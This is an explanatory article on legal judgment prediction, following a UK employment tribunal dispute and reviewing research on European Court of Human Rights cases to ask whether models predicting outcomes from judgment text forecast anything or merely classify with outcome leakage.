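# Legal judgment prediction and case outcome classification: does predicting court outcomes measure legal reasoning?

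## How court cases become prediction tasks

In legal judgment prediction tasks, a computer model uses the text of a court case to predict the court's decision, such as whether an employer dismissed a worker unfairly or a state violated someone's human rights. Scholars have tried to predict court decisions since at least the 1960s. According to *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023), the work picked up in recent years because official policies encouraged courts to publish their judgments and because machine learning became more efficient and popular. Much of the hope is that predictions will help people make practical decisions, such as whether a worker should bring a claim or an employer should settle one.

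Whether a system could help them depends mostly on which text it takes as input, who wrote that text, and when. This is easiest to see by following a single dispute.

### One dispute, document by document

On 30 September 2025 the operations manager of a drain-maintenance firm lost his temper in a meeting with three of its directors, swore and walked off the site, leaving his work phone, laptop and keys behind. That afternoon he messaged one of the directors to give four weeks' notice, and then asked several times what work he should do during that time. On 2 October a director replied by letter that his conduct amounted to resigning on the spot, that it would not be appropriate for him to come back, and that he would get no notice pay. These details come from the judge's reasons in *Nathan Horner v Octane Draincare Ltd* (2026), a case before the Employment Tribunals, which decide disputes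 between workers and employers in Great Britain.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *What are the Employment Tribunals?* explains that almost every claimant must first attempt conciliation through Acas, the public conciliation service. In this case, conciliation lasted until 10 November, and the manager filed his claim form (the ET1) the next day. He made two claims, one for unfair dismissal and one for wrongful dismissal, which concerned his notice pay. A claim is one specific legal demand or alleged violation on which the court must rule. According to HM Courts and Tribunals Service's guide *How to respond to an employment tribunal claim (T422)*, an employer has 28 days to answer on a response form (the ET3). The judiciary's page *Before the hearing* explains that both sides then disclose their relevant documents, compile them into one indexed file called the bundle, and finally exchange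 witness statements.

| Stage | What exists | Who produces it | In this dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quarrel | Contract, messages, letters | The parties, at the time | September and October 2025 |
| Claim | Claim form (ET1) | The worker | 11 November 2025 |
| Response | Response form (ET3) | The employer | The firm defends the claim |
| Preparation | Orders, sometimes a list of issues | The tribunal | November 2025 to May 2026 |
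| Evidence | Bundle and witness statements | The parties | February 2026 |
| Hearing | Oral evidence and argument | Witnesses and parties | 28 May 2026, by video |
| Judgment | Decision and reasons | The judge | 28 May 2026 |

At the hearing, the judge still had to ask whether the manager was claiming that the firm's behaviour had driven him to resign or that the firm had dismissed him. He meant that the firm had dismissed him with the letter. The firm said he had resigned, and offered no oral evidence. The director who represented it had not received the manager's statement and bundle, apparently because a colleague had not passed them on.

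The judge found that the manager had resigned with notice by message, and that the firm had turned the resignation into a dismissal by refusing to let him work the notice. The unfair dismissal claim succeeded because the law requires the employer to prove a fair reason, and the firm had put none forward. The wrongful dismissal claim failed because the judge held that the manager's own conduct was a serious enough breach of contract to let the firm dismiss him without notice. The manager received £1,759.14, after a 75% reduction for his part in what happened.

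A written judgment of this kind has a fairly fixed structure. The rule that the Tribunal Procedure Committee (2026) quotes in its *Reply to the Consultation on Possible Changes to the Procedure Rules* requires a tribunal to identify the issues, state its findings of fact on those issues, identify the relevant law, and apply that law to the findings. The facts section, in which the court sets out what happened, matters most for prediction research. In the drain case it runs to thirteen paragraphs. The judge wrote them after hearing the evidence, with the decision known or in view, and chose what to include by its relevance to the issues.

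### Cutting the judgment into an input and a label

Claim and response forms are largely closed to researchers, as Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) note in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, so researchers usually can't use them to predict results. When a claim settles through Acas, the tribunal service destroys the file after twelve months. Published judgments are free and plentiful, so dataset builders use those instead.

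*The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek and colleagues, 2024) follows a fairly typical procedure. The team started with 52,339 tribunal cases from 2011 to 2023 and dropped the one-page decisions, many of which record only that a claimant withdrew or an employer never replied. That left 19,090 cases. The language model GPT-4-turbo then extracted the facts, the claims, the outcome and several other items from each judgment. The team discarded cases in which the model found no substantial facts or claims, leaving 14,582. The input for each case is a summary of the facts, about 80 words on average, joined to a shorter statement of the claims. The label is one of four outcomes: the claimant wins, loses, partly wins, or "other". For the test cases, a doctoral student in law assigned the label after studying the full judgment.

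For the drain case, the input might describe an operations manager who walked out of a meeting, gave four weeks' notice by message the same day, received a letter refusing to have him back, and claims unfair and wrongful dismissal. The label would be "partly wins". Watson and colleagues give each claim its own row, so the same facts would appear once with the label "win" and once with "loss".

*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) took the facts section directly from the European Court of Human Rights' final judgment. It labelled a case "violation" if the court found a breach of at least one article of the European Convention on Human Rights. The "no violation" cases included complaints the court rejected as inadmissible on their merits.

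### From text to outcome

The oldest kind of model still in regular use is a word-count classifier. It turns each case into a long row of numbers, one for every word or short phrase in a fixed vocabulary. A common scheme, TF-IDF, makes the number large when a phrase is frequent in this case and rare in the others. Training then finds a weight for every phrase and every outcome, and the score of outcome $k$ is a plain sum,

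$$s_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the number for phrase $j$, $w_{kj}$ its weight and $b_k$ a constant. The outcome with the highest score is the answer. Watson and colleagues used the 5,000 most frequent phrases and got their best results with sequences of three words. Such a model has no representation of who did what to whom. Its great convenience is that a researcher can list the weights and see which phrases push the answer which way.

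A fine-tuned transformer starts from a network, such as BERT, already trained on a large amount of general text. The network splits the case into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each one as a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list based on the other tokens, so that "notice" in "four weeks' notice" ends up with a different representation from "notice" in "did not notice". Researchers add a small output layer that gives one score per outcome, then train the whole network on the labelled cases; Xie and colleagues went through their training set five times. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and the hierarchical version that Medvedeva and colleagues built accepted 1,024, but their average facts section was about 2,000 words long, so the model never received the later part of a long case.

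Researchers who prompt a language model may not train it on court cases themselves. Watson and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek a description of the claim and a summary of the facts, and told it to predict the outcome for the claimant in exactly one word: win, lose or other. The zero-shot prompt contained nothing more, while the few-shot prompt also included five solved examples. Because judgments are public, the model's original training data may have included the case it is asked to predict. Researchers therefore check its knowledge cutoff, the date after which no material should appear in its training data.

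### Identification, classification and forecasting

These methods all produce the same kind of output, which is one reason quite different tasks are all called "prediction". In *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023) proposed separating three of these tasks, because lawyers take "prediction" to refer to the future.

Outcome identification means finding the decision in a text that states it. In the drain case, that would mean finding the line near the top of the judgment where the judge allows the unfair dismissal claim. This is useful clerical work, and Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues automated it in *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts* to replace manual data collection.

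Case outcome classification means identifying a court's decision from text written after the case was decided that does not openly state the result. Medvedeva and colleagues call this outcome-based judgement categorisation. A model does this when its input is the judge's thirteen paragraphs of findings or a summary of them. The risk is outcome leakage, which is information in the input that exists only because the outcome is known. The simplest example is a phrase in the findings that gives away the result.

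Outcome forecasting means predicting a court's decision from documents that existed before the court made it, such as a claim form, a lawyer's brief, a docket filing or a summary the court issued earlier. In the drain case, a forecaster in November 2025 would have had the manager's claim form and perhaps the firm's response, but would not have known which account the judge would accept.

### Measuring success

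Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right, and it can be misleading by itself. Suppose 77 of the 100 human rights cases in a test set ended in a violation. A program that always answers "violation", whatever the text, scores 77%. The accuracy reached by always giving the most common outcome is called the majority baseline, and a system that does not beat it has shown very little ability to predict outcomes.

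Macro-F1 exposes the trick. For each outcome, precision is the share of the system's answers of that kind that were right, and recall is the share of the real cases of that kind that it found. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low whenever either one is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the outcomes, so that 23 cases count for as much as 77. For "violation" the lazy program has precision 0.77 and recall 1, giving an F1 of 0.87. For "no violation" it finds nothing and scores 0. The average is 0.44. Now compare a second, invented system that recognises 60 of the 77 violations and 17 of the 23 other cases:

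| System | Accuracy | F1, violation | F1, no violation | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "violation" | 77% | 0.87 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Tells some cases apart | 77% | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The two have identical accuracy, and only one has extracted anything from the text.

Baselines also depend on the data. In the test sets of Medvedeva and colleagues, always answering "violation" would have been right for 58% of the cases from 2019 and 67% of those from 2020. In the tribunal data of Watson and colleagues, the most common outcome is a loss, at 48.8% of claims. Always answering "loss" on claims in those proportions would give a macro-F1 of about 0.22, because it would score zero on the other two outcomes. A macro-F1 of 0.6 therefore means something different in the two courts.

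The way researchers split cases into training and test sets also matters. With a random split, a model can train on judgments from 2019 and be tested on a case from 2012. A chronological split trains on earlier cases and tests on later ones, which is closer to real use because the law and the disputes change. Medvedeva and colleagues, for example, trained on judgments from 2000 to 2018 and tested on those from 2019. But even with a chronological split, the task is still classification rather than forecasting if the input is the facts section of a judgment, because the person who wrote it already knew the result.

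Someone deciding whether to settle would also want a probability. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, of 50 claims to which a system gives a 70% chance, about 35 should succeed. Good calibration is not enough either, because a program that put the chance of a violation at 77% for every case in the set of 100 would be perfectly calibrated but no help with any particular case.

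### The courts that recur

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints, nearly always from individuals or organisations, that a state has violated the Convention. It also publishes "communicated cases", summaries of an applicant's complaint that it sends to the government concerned, often years before it decides. The UK Employment Tribunal, the setting of the drain case, can rule on several claims in one judgment and can end a claim on technical grounds without weighing the facts. *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair, 2026) separates such disposals from decisions on the merits.

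The US Supreme Court mostly reviews the decisions of lower courts. Researchers who predict its rulings often use a database of some 240 variables coded by experts, with no case text. State and federal civil courts in the US keep electronic records of what the parties file during a case. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) uses 102,721 cases from these courts, with 835,190 filings and court orders. Plaintiffs lost 44% of these cases, won 22% and settled 34%. A dataset built only from judgments would miss most of the settlements.

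Much of the literature is about Chinese criminal courts. Medvedeva and McBride counted 78 papers on China among the 171 they reviewed, and one widely used dataset, CAIL2018, has more than two million cases. The usual task in this work is to predict the applicable articles of law, the charge and the penalty from a description of the facts.

### Two separate questions

For any of these courts, a high score does not establish that the system forecasts outcomes or that its correct answers show legal reasoning. Legal reasoning here means identifying the issue, stating the law and applying it to the facts, roughly as the tribunal's rule on judgments requires.

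In the drain case, a system could do legal reasoning without forecasting, or the reverse. Given the judge's findings, it might reason correctly that the manager had given notice, that refusing to let him work it was a dismissal, that the firm had to prove a fair reason, and that it had offered none. This would not be forecasting, because the judge had already decided the case. Another system, given only the claim form in November 2025, might have answered "win" for unfair dismissal because most such claims in its training data had succeeded. It would have been right six months before the judge ruled, without applying any law to the facts.

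## The dispute over the word prediction

The argument over whether such systems predict anything dates from October 2016, when researchers at University College London, Sheffield and Pennsylvania announced a program that had predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy. Their announcement, *AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016), presented it as the first method to predict the outcomes of a major international court from the text of its cases. The researchers said they did not expect AI to replace judges or lawyers, but headline writers still asked whether it would.

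### What went into the 2016 model

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, used 584 cases on Articles 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), 6 (fair trials) and 8 (private and family life) of the Convention. They picked equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would score 50%. They removed the operative provisions, where the court announces its decision, and turned the rest into frequencies of the 2,000 most common phrases of one to four words. They also grouped phrases that tend to appear in the same cases into 30 "topics". A linear classifier then learned a weight for each phrase or topic. They trained it on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth, with all years mixed together.

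The best result, 79%, came from combining the topics with the "Circumstances", the part of the facts section where the court recounts what happened to the applicant. The Circumstances alone gave 76%, and the section with the legal arguments gave only 62%.

A forecast would naturally use the applications and briefs that people send to the court, but Aletras and colleagues had no access to them. They used judgments instead, which they called a "crude" stand-in, and concluded that the method should work on applications too if the two kinds of text are similar enough. They had some reasons to expect the texts to be similar. The court has limited powers to find facts and mostly relies on what national courts have established. It also has to describe events in neutral terms. In most cases, the parties seemed to agree about what had happened and disputed only whether it was a violation.

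Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, rejected the Circumstances section as a stand-in for material available before the decision. The court releases that section together with the decision, so they compared the exercise to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal yesterday from a nutritional analysis of what was on the plate at the time. Their main argument is that a judge who knows which way a case will go has reason to bring forward the facts that support the result and leave out the awkward ones, and can do so in a neutral tone. Even if the parties accept the court's finished account, that does not help much, because a forecaster needs to know how each side described events before the court wrote its version.

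They also objected to the choice of cases. In 2015 the court rejected or struck out roughly 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments on the merits, so a model trained on judgments is missing the outcomes most applicants receive. Aletras and colleagues further limited the data to cases in English under three articles, and artificially balanced it so that each outcome made up half the cases.

The 2016 experiment does not test the "if", so the critics were right on this point. The defence has some merit for this court, because most of the facts are already settled when a case reaches it. It is much weaker for a court of first instance, where the judge often has to decide what happened, as in the drain case.

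Aletras and colleagues also drew a conclusion about judges. Because the facts gave better results than the legal arguments, they saw some support for legal realism, the view that judges in hard cases respond mainly to the facts and less to legal rules. Pasquale and Cashwell replied that the design came close to assuming this, partly because most cases that fail on purely procedural rules never entered the dataset. In addition, 360 of the 584 cases had no law section, so the classifier had no legal arguments to use for them. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged this and attributed the gaps to complaints that the court had found inadmissible and that therefore counted as non-violations. That cannot explain all the gaps, since only 292 cases were non-violations and at least 68 violations must have lacked the section too. With so many sections missing, the 62% is poor evidence about how much legal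 argument matters to judges.

### Taking the court's arguments out

In 2020 Masha Medvedeva and two colleagues at Groningen tried to repeat the experiment. They could not rebuild the original dataset because the case numbers were unavailable, so they made a new one from the English-language judgments in the court's database.

They also pointed out that cutting the operative provisions is not enough to hide the outcome from a model, because the court sometimes states its conclusion while it is still arguing for it. For instance, a sentence in the law section of a 2003 case against France begins "The Court has found a violation of Articles 8 and 14". Aletras and colleagues had included law sections in some of their inputs, and text from those sections probably reached their best model through the topics. One of the topics that counted most heavily towards a violation of Article 8 consists almost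 entirely of fragments of Article 8 itself, such as "law democratic society" and "prevention disorder crime". The court usually quotes the article at the start of its legal analysis.

The Groningen team removed the law section, the separate opinions and the judges' names, and kept the procedure and the facts. Guessing would score 50% in every row below.

| Experiment | Cases | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
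| Aletras and colleagues, 2016 | 584, three articles | Circumstances and topics | 79% |
| Groningen, 2020 | 1,942, same three articles | Procedure and facts | 77% |
| Groningen, 2020 | Nine articles | Procedure and facts | 75% |
| Groningen, 2020, older cases for training, newer for testing | Three articles | Procedure and facts | 58% to 68% |
| Groningen, 2020 | Nine articles | Judges' surnames only | 65% |

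The fall from 79% to 77% is smaller than one might expect from removing the court's arguments, but the two datasets differ so much that it is hard to say how much those arguments had contributed. Accuracy fell much more when the team trained on judgments up to 2013 and tested on later ones. In a control run with equally little training data but mixed years, accuracy stayed nearly level, so the smaller training set does not explain the drop. The most uncomfortable result is that a model given only the judges' surnames, and no facts, comes within ten points of one given the court's whole account of the case.

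At that stage the Groningen researchers still defended using the facts section of judgments as input. They reasoned that the court sends the government a statement of the facts long before it decides, so the facts exist in substance years ahead of the judgment. Medvedeva's own later work undermined this argument. In 2021, Medvedeva and colleagues compared the two kinds of text and found that models did far worse on the early statements than on the facts sections.

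### Three tasks and a count of 171 papers

In *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, published online in January 2022, Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols reviewed 27 earlier papers to determine whether each had identified, classified or forecast outcomes. They argued that the task depends on the input, so a researcher who does not know how a court produces its documents cannot tell which task an experiment involves, however good the algorithm. They suggested that researchers stop using "prediction" and name the task instead.

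Medvedeva also named her doctoral thesis after the three tasks. According to *Medvedeva defends her PhD on Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decision* (2022), from the legal-technology research project COHUBICOL, she argued in the thesis that predicting decisions and making them are very different processes, and opposed replacing judges with algorithms. She had built a website, JURI Says, that forecasts European human rights decisions from information available many years before the verdict. The best-known critic of the word "prediction" therefore still supports forecasting, and her complaint is that few people try it.

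To quantify "few", Medvedeva and McBride collected papers in English, published from 2014 to August 2023, that reported experiments on court decisions, and checked whether each paper's input could have existed before the court decided. They included studies that use coded variables instead of text, but excluded work on other legal decisions, such as those of the World Intellectual Property Organization. They relied on each paper's description of its own dataset, and they expected to have found most of the literature but not all of it.

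Of 171 papers, 12 passed, or about 7%. Three more might have, but their data are private and outsiders cannot check whether all of it predates the judgment. Seven of the 12 used text:

- two used the European Court of Human Rights' communicated cases;
- two used the decisions of lower courts to predict what a higher court would do;
- the other three used plaintiffs' claims, complaint documents and legal briefs.

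Most of the rest used coded variables, mainly for the US Supreme Court, and one study of asylum cases also used the weather and news trends. Across the 12 papers and nine courts, scores ranged from 56% to 79%. Among the papers that took their text from judgments, Medvedeva and McBride mention one that scored 99% for French courts and another that scored 98% for the European court.

This contrast is easy to over-read because some of the 12 papers report accuracy, some F1 and some a correlation coefficient, and the majority baseline differs from court to court. A score of 61% in one court may therefore be a better result than 79% in another. The gap between 79% and 99% does not measure outcome leakage either, because it combines the effect of the input with differences in courts, disputes and amounts of data. Isolating the effect of the input requires the same cases in both forms of input.

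Researchers outside the field soon cited the count. In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) treated the problem as a case of data leakage, the general machine-learning term for problems like outcome leakage, and noted that leakage affects hundreds of papers across the sciences. Their account of the error is harsher than the survey supports, because they write that the flawed studies use judgment text that contains the verdict. Some do, but Medvedeva and McBride's complaint is mainly about facts sections, to which some researchers add the court's reasoning. A score is worthless as evidence of prediction if the input contains the verdict, but a score based on a facts section written by the judge is only hard to interpret, and it takes further experiments to find out how much of it reflects prediction.

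### The objection to the standard benchmarks

Most research groups compare their systems on shared datasets, or benchmarks, and Medvedeva and McBride single out three. CAIL2018 is a large collection of Chinese criminal cases. LexGLUE, which Aletras co-authored, is a set of tests of legal language understanding in English, two of which are based on European Court of Human Rights cases. ILDC is a corpus of Indian court documents for predicting and explaining judgments. In all three, the input comes from the judgment whose outcome the model has to give.

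Medvedeva and McBride argue that a score on such data does not show how well a system would predict future judgments, and that a lawyer who wants the outcome of a decided case can read it. They also argue that when a community adopts a dataset as its standard, newcomers assume that the task is meaningful and that a higher score means progress on it. At least 27 of the 171 papers deal with the European court, for which the data are easy to get. Medvedeva and McBride knew of no research showing that a gain on one of these benchmarks carries over to undecided cases, and the only direct evidence they had, the 2021 comparison, suggested the opposite. They suspect that competition over scores above 90% discourages people from publishing an honestly obtained 65%.

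They would let researchers train a system on judgments or anything else, since imperfect extra data could still help. Only the test has to use material from before the decision, ideally from cases that are still pending. They also want researchers to say who would use the system and at what stage. For example, a person deciding whether to apply to the European court does not have the court's summary of the complaint, because the court writes it only after the application arrives. The same summary could help an applicant decide later whether to settle.

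### What the replies settle

The most common reply is that "prediction" is ordinary machine-learning vocabulary. A model predicts whenever it labels an example that was not in its training data, even if a court decided the case decades ago. Medvedeva and McBride accept this usage, but they think the problem goes beyond terminology, because researchers also advertise these systems to people who want to know about the future.

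Strickson and De La Iglesia, who built a model for UK court judgments in 2020, openly define legal judgment prediction as predicting the outcome given only the case document. The uses they list include helping judges at the drafting stage and finding the most important words and phrases in a judgment. A judge halfway through a draft may have written the findings but not the ruling, so the facts section could be available in time for a prediction. But the model would have learned from finished judgments, whose authors knew the outcome. Medvedeva and McBride also firmly oppose judges deferring to such a system, or even using one to check a proposed decision.

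Xie and colleagues, who were aware of the debate, gave a more specific defence. They kept "prediction" for their employment tribunal task because they had deliberately left out explicit information about the outcome. The models and the legal experts saw only the same facts and claims, which makes the comparison between them fair. The design also rules out outcome identification, since no sentence in the input is meant to give the result. But the task is still not a forecast, because by their own description the facts and claims are the judges' summaries of what the parties stated before or during the hearing. Watson and colleagues later examined how much of the result can still be inferred from such summaries, using claims from the same tribunals.

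Other researchers prefer to change the name. Xie and colleagues trace the alternative, case outcome classification, to a discussion that included Santosh and colleagues and Medvedeva's group. The name is less exciting, but the task it describes is useful in its own right. When Aletras and colleagues inspected the topics with the largest weights, they found patterns that a human rights lawyer would recognise. Long prison sentences were associated with no violation of Article 3, and failures to enforce domestic judgments with a violation of Article 6. The method required no legal annotation to find these patterns, which makes it useful to a scholar surveying thousands of cases, even if their outcomes are already known.

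In the model built by Aletras and colleagues, one topic that pointed towards no violation of Article 3 was about killings, with words such as "bullet" and "perpetrator". They explain that the main claim in these cases concerned the right to life under Article 2, and that the court, having dealt with that claim, rarely went on to consider Article 3 separately. The topic therefore helped the model get the label right because of how the court organises its work, not because killings seldom involve inhuman treatment.

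Part of this dispute is about words, and an author can end it with one sentence saying when the input text was written and by whom. Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on what to call the task. Aletras and colleagues believed that facts sections resemble applications closely enough, and Pasquale and Cashwell disagreed. A researcher can check this by comparing both documents for the same cases. Xie and colleagues treated the removal of explicit results as sufficient, which a researcher can test by looking for remaining traces. Even a genuine forecast would not settle the claim about legal realism. A system could forecast well from applications by picking up which country the complaint is against or which judges are likely to sit, and its success would show very little about the role of rules and facts in the decision.

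### Usage since the survey

The 7% figure dates from August 2023, and work with large language models has grown a great deal since. Two later reviews of that work count other things. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, sort benchmarks by task design, dataset and metric. They still cite CAIL2018 as evidence that language models perform well at legal judgment prediction, although the dataset dates from 2018, before today's language models existed. But they insist that accuracy is not enough, since a model may reach a legally correct answer through invalid reasoning. Concern about reasoning has become mainstream faster than concern about when the input was written.

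In *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models*, judgment prediction makes up 17% of the legal uses studied. Of the papers on judgment prediction, 23 (95.8%) treat it as classification, and six also include a reasoning task. "Classification" in that review means choosing an answer from a fixed list, such as guilty or not guilty, so it would include a true forecast made from a claim form. The 95.8% therefore measures something different from Medvedeva and McBride's count.

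## The same cases described before and after judgment

If a judgment's facts section were a fair substitute for the documents that came before it, a model should predict outcomes about as well from either. The fullest comparison of the two on the same cases is a 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights.

### How the facts change on the way to judgment

Medvedeva and McBride point out that facts often emerge during litigation. Each side adds to its account in response to the other's, and witnesses at the hearing may say something different from what they said earlier. In lower courts the two sides usually disagree about what happened, so the judge has to decide, and then keeps only the facts that matter under the legal rules the judge thinks apply.

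In *Legal Fact Prediction*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) give the example of a restaurant in China whose landlord sued it for about 142,000 yuan. According to the landlord's evidence, the restaurant had still not moved out on 7 July 2023. The restaurant produced a closure request and a chat record to show that it had left on 31 May. The court found that it had not moved out before 7 July and had not paid June's rent, and awarded the landlord about 36,000 yuan. Anyone who knows which date the court accepted can work out who won the argument about June's rent. In the drain case, too, the judge's findings settled whether the manager had resigned or the firm had dismissed him.

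Judges also have to arrange the facts they keep into a story, and Leubsdorf (2001), in *The Structure of Judicial Opinions*, observes that the result of the case should fit naturally into it. A judge who upholds a conviction writes a detective story from the viewpoint of the detective who finds the proof, while a judge who overturns one writes something closer to Kafka's *The Trial*, from the viewpoint of a defendant who was manipulated into confessing. Sometimes the majority and the dissent in the same case each tell one of these stories.

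US juries rarely say which facts they found, so an appeal court assumes the version most favourable to the winner at trial that the evidence allows. A model given the appeal court's opinion therefore receives facts inferred from the verdict, although the court may still overturn that verdict.

Tippett, Alexander and colleagues (2022) repeat Pasquale and Cashwell's criticism in *Does Lawyering Matter?*, calling fact statements "highly selective summaries" of the record. Medvedeva and McBride quote this passage, which reports an argument about how judges write, not a finding. It does not establish how much tailoring the facts helps a model.

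Aletras and colleagues had hoped that the European court would be less affected, but people who have worked there seem less sure. For *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), legal experts, including a former case lawyer at the court, marked the facts that bear on a violation. Their guidelines warn that the court's fact descriptions "are not objective". The Registry, the court's staff, has already trimmed the applicant's allegations, and the final text comes after the government and the applicant have answered each other.

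Researchers still use these texts. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) call their task "legal case forecasting", but they gave the language model GPT-5.4 the facts "as the Court sees them after hearing both parties". They also gave it a list of the earlier rulings that the court cited in its reasoning, which nobody could have had before the court wrote that reasoning. They disclose this, and the choice is defensible because they mainly wanted to study the quality of the model's arguments, but the word "forecasting" is harder to defend.

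### The 2021 comparison

The European court communicates roughly 15% to 20% of applications to the government concerned. The document it sends summarizes the complaint and asks the government questions. In a 2014 case against Hungary, for instance, the court asked whether cramped prison conditions amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment. These questions are useful to a forecaster because they often show how the court sees the complaint in legal terms.

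Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues (2020) had already used these documents for forecasting in *JURI SAYS* and reported 75% accuracy, but they gave no comparable score for the facts sections of the same cases. In 2021 Medvedeva and colleagues tested both kinds of text. They used application numbers to link each communicated case to the later ruling, and took the facts from that ruling. Where the court had merged or split applications in the meantime, they kept a single pair of documents so that both versions covered exactly the same cases.

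For each test year from 2016 to 2020, they trained on cases that the court had decided in earlier years. They dropped older violations from the training set until both outcomes were equally common, and left the test year as it was. They then ran three models on each version:

- a linear support vector machine (SVM), which is a word-count classifier, with phrases of one to five words from the whole text;
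- H-BERT, a transformer that takes up to 128 tokens from each of the first eight paragraphs;
- LEGAL-BERT, a transformer with pre-training on legal texts, which takes 512 tokens at most.

The table gives macro-F1. "Early" means the communicated case and "facts" means the facts section.

| Test year | Training cases | SVM, early | SVM, facts | H-BERT, early | H-BERT, facts | LEGAL-BERT, early | LEGAL-BERT, facts |
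|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 640 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 2017 | 976 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 2018 | 1,386 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 2019 | 1,806 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2020 | 2,264 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

From 2016 to 2019, every model did much better with the facts section than with the description written before judgment. In their survey, Medvedeva and McBride quote H-BERT's 2019 scores, 0.92 against 0.64. That gap of 0.28 is H-BERT's widest in the five years, and the other two models also had their widest gaps in 2019. H-BERT's gap from 2016 to 2018 was between 0.16 and 0.18, which is more representative.

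The choice of model mattered far less for forecasting. With facts sections, the transformers beat the SVM by 0.05 to 0.13 in those four years. With communicated cases, H-BERT never beat the SVM by more than 0.02 and scored slightly below it in 2019 and 2020, while LEGAL-BERT scored below it every year. Forecasting scores were also no higher with 2,264 training cases than with 640.

In 2020 the gap disappeared because the scores on facts sections fell sharply. H-BERT had identified 93% of the violations in 2019, but it identified only 38% in 2020. When it predicted a violation, it was still right 91% of the time. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for a cause in the length of the cases, their vocabulary, the mix of countries, the number of rulings, the court's policies and the format of its documents. They found none and called the year an anomaly. A model whose score falls from 0.92 to 0.56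 in one year has probably not learned much that is stable about human rights law.

The forecasting scores also look different beside the majority baseline. The next table compares the two, using the models' accuracy on communicated cases.

| Test year | Violations | Always "violation" | SVM | H-BERT | LEGAL-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 309 of 519 | 59.5% | 68% | 68% | 66% |
| 2019 | 311 of 540 | 57.6% | 67% | 65% | 61% |
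| 2020 | 342 of 509 | 67.2% | 65% | 62% | 60% |

In the two better years the best forecaster beat the baseline by about nine points. In 2020 all three fell below it by two to seven points, and the same models with facts sections also fell below it. Accuracy is a slightly harsh measure here, because the models were trained on sets in which half the cases were violations and tested on a year in which two thirds were. On macro-F1 the always-"violation" program would score only 0.40 in 2020, and every model beats that. So the models had picked up some signal from the early documents, but always predicting a violation would have been more accurate that year.

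### What the gap contains

The communicated cases are a little shorter than the facts sections, at about 1,800 words on average, which could explain the gap. To test this, Medvedeva and colleagues cut text from the middle of each facts section until it was about as long as the matching communicated case, then ran the SVM again. It scored 0.77 for 2018, 0.83 for 2019 and 0.61 for 2020, compared with 0.78, 0.79 and 0.62 before the cut. They concluded that the final ruling affects how the court describes the facts.

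They also compared the 100 phrases to which the SVM gave the most weight. These averaged 2.475 words for facts sections and 1.405 for communicated cases. If the court used set formulas for each kind of result, we would expect longer phrases in the facts sections. But the only example phrases they give, "public prosecutor" and "minor offences", come from the communicated cases. The longer phrases might equally be formulas for a type of dispute that usually ends one way.

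The length control rules out only differences in length. Two texts can have the same number of words while only one includes the government's answer. A communicated case gives the applicant's side, and the court investigates and hears the state afterwards. Medvedeva and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that models predict better from facts sections because those sections describe the events better. This explanation differs from the one that the result shaped the wording. Watson and colleagues state explicitly that scores may fall with early documents both because the leakage is gone and because legally relevant information is missing.

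The forecasting models recognised violations better than non-violations, which Medvedeva and colleagues note as a sign of the one-sidedness. Some of that difference comes from the make-up of the test set. With 57.6% violations, as in 2019, a coin flip would score an F1 of about 0.54 on violations and 0.46 on non-violations. H-BERT had a smaller gap on the communicated cases that year, scoring 0.67 on violations and 0.61 on non-violations.

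The way the team built the "no violation" class may be another factor. The class includes inadmissible complaints, which end in an admissibility decision rather than a judgment, so their facts can only come from that decision, a different kind of document. A classifier could learn to tell decisions from judgments and label every decision "no violation", which would always be correct in this dataset. The communicated cases contain no such cue, because the court writes them before it knows the outcome.

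The transformers' results fit this suspicion. They receive only the opening of a text, which Medvedeva and colleagues say is mostly about the procedure and the applicant, yet they beat an SVM that receives the full text. If the court began to draft its judgments more like its decisions, a cue of this kind would suddenly fail and the models would miss violations, as they did in 2020. But the team reported that the format had not changed, so this remains a guess.

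It helps to write the gap as a sum. Let $S_{\text{facts}}$ be the score with facts sections, $S_{\text{early}}$ the score with communicated cases, and $S_{\text{both}}$ the score that the same model would get from a document with both sides' accounts and evidence, written before the ruling. Then

$$S_{\text{facts}} - S_{\text{early}} = (S_{\text{facts}} - S_{\text{both}}) + (S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{early}}).$$

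The 2021 experiment measured only the total difference in score between the two descriptions of a case, which for H-BERT in 2018 was 0.16. That difference combines the effect of information missing from the earlier description with the effect of what the ruling adds to the later one. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because it had no document with the full information but without what the ruling adds.

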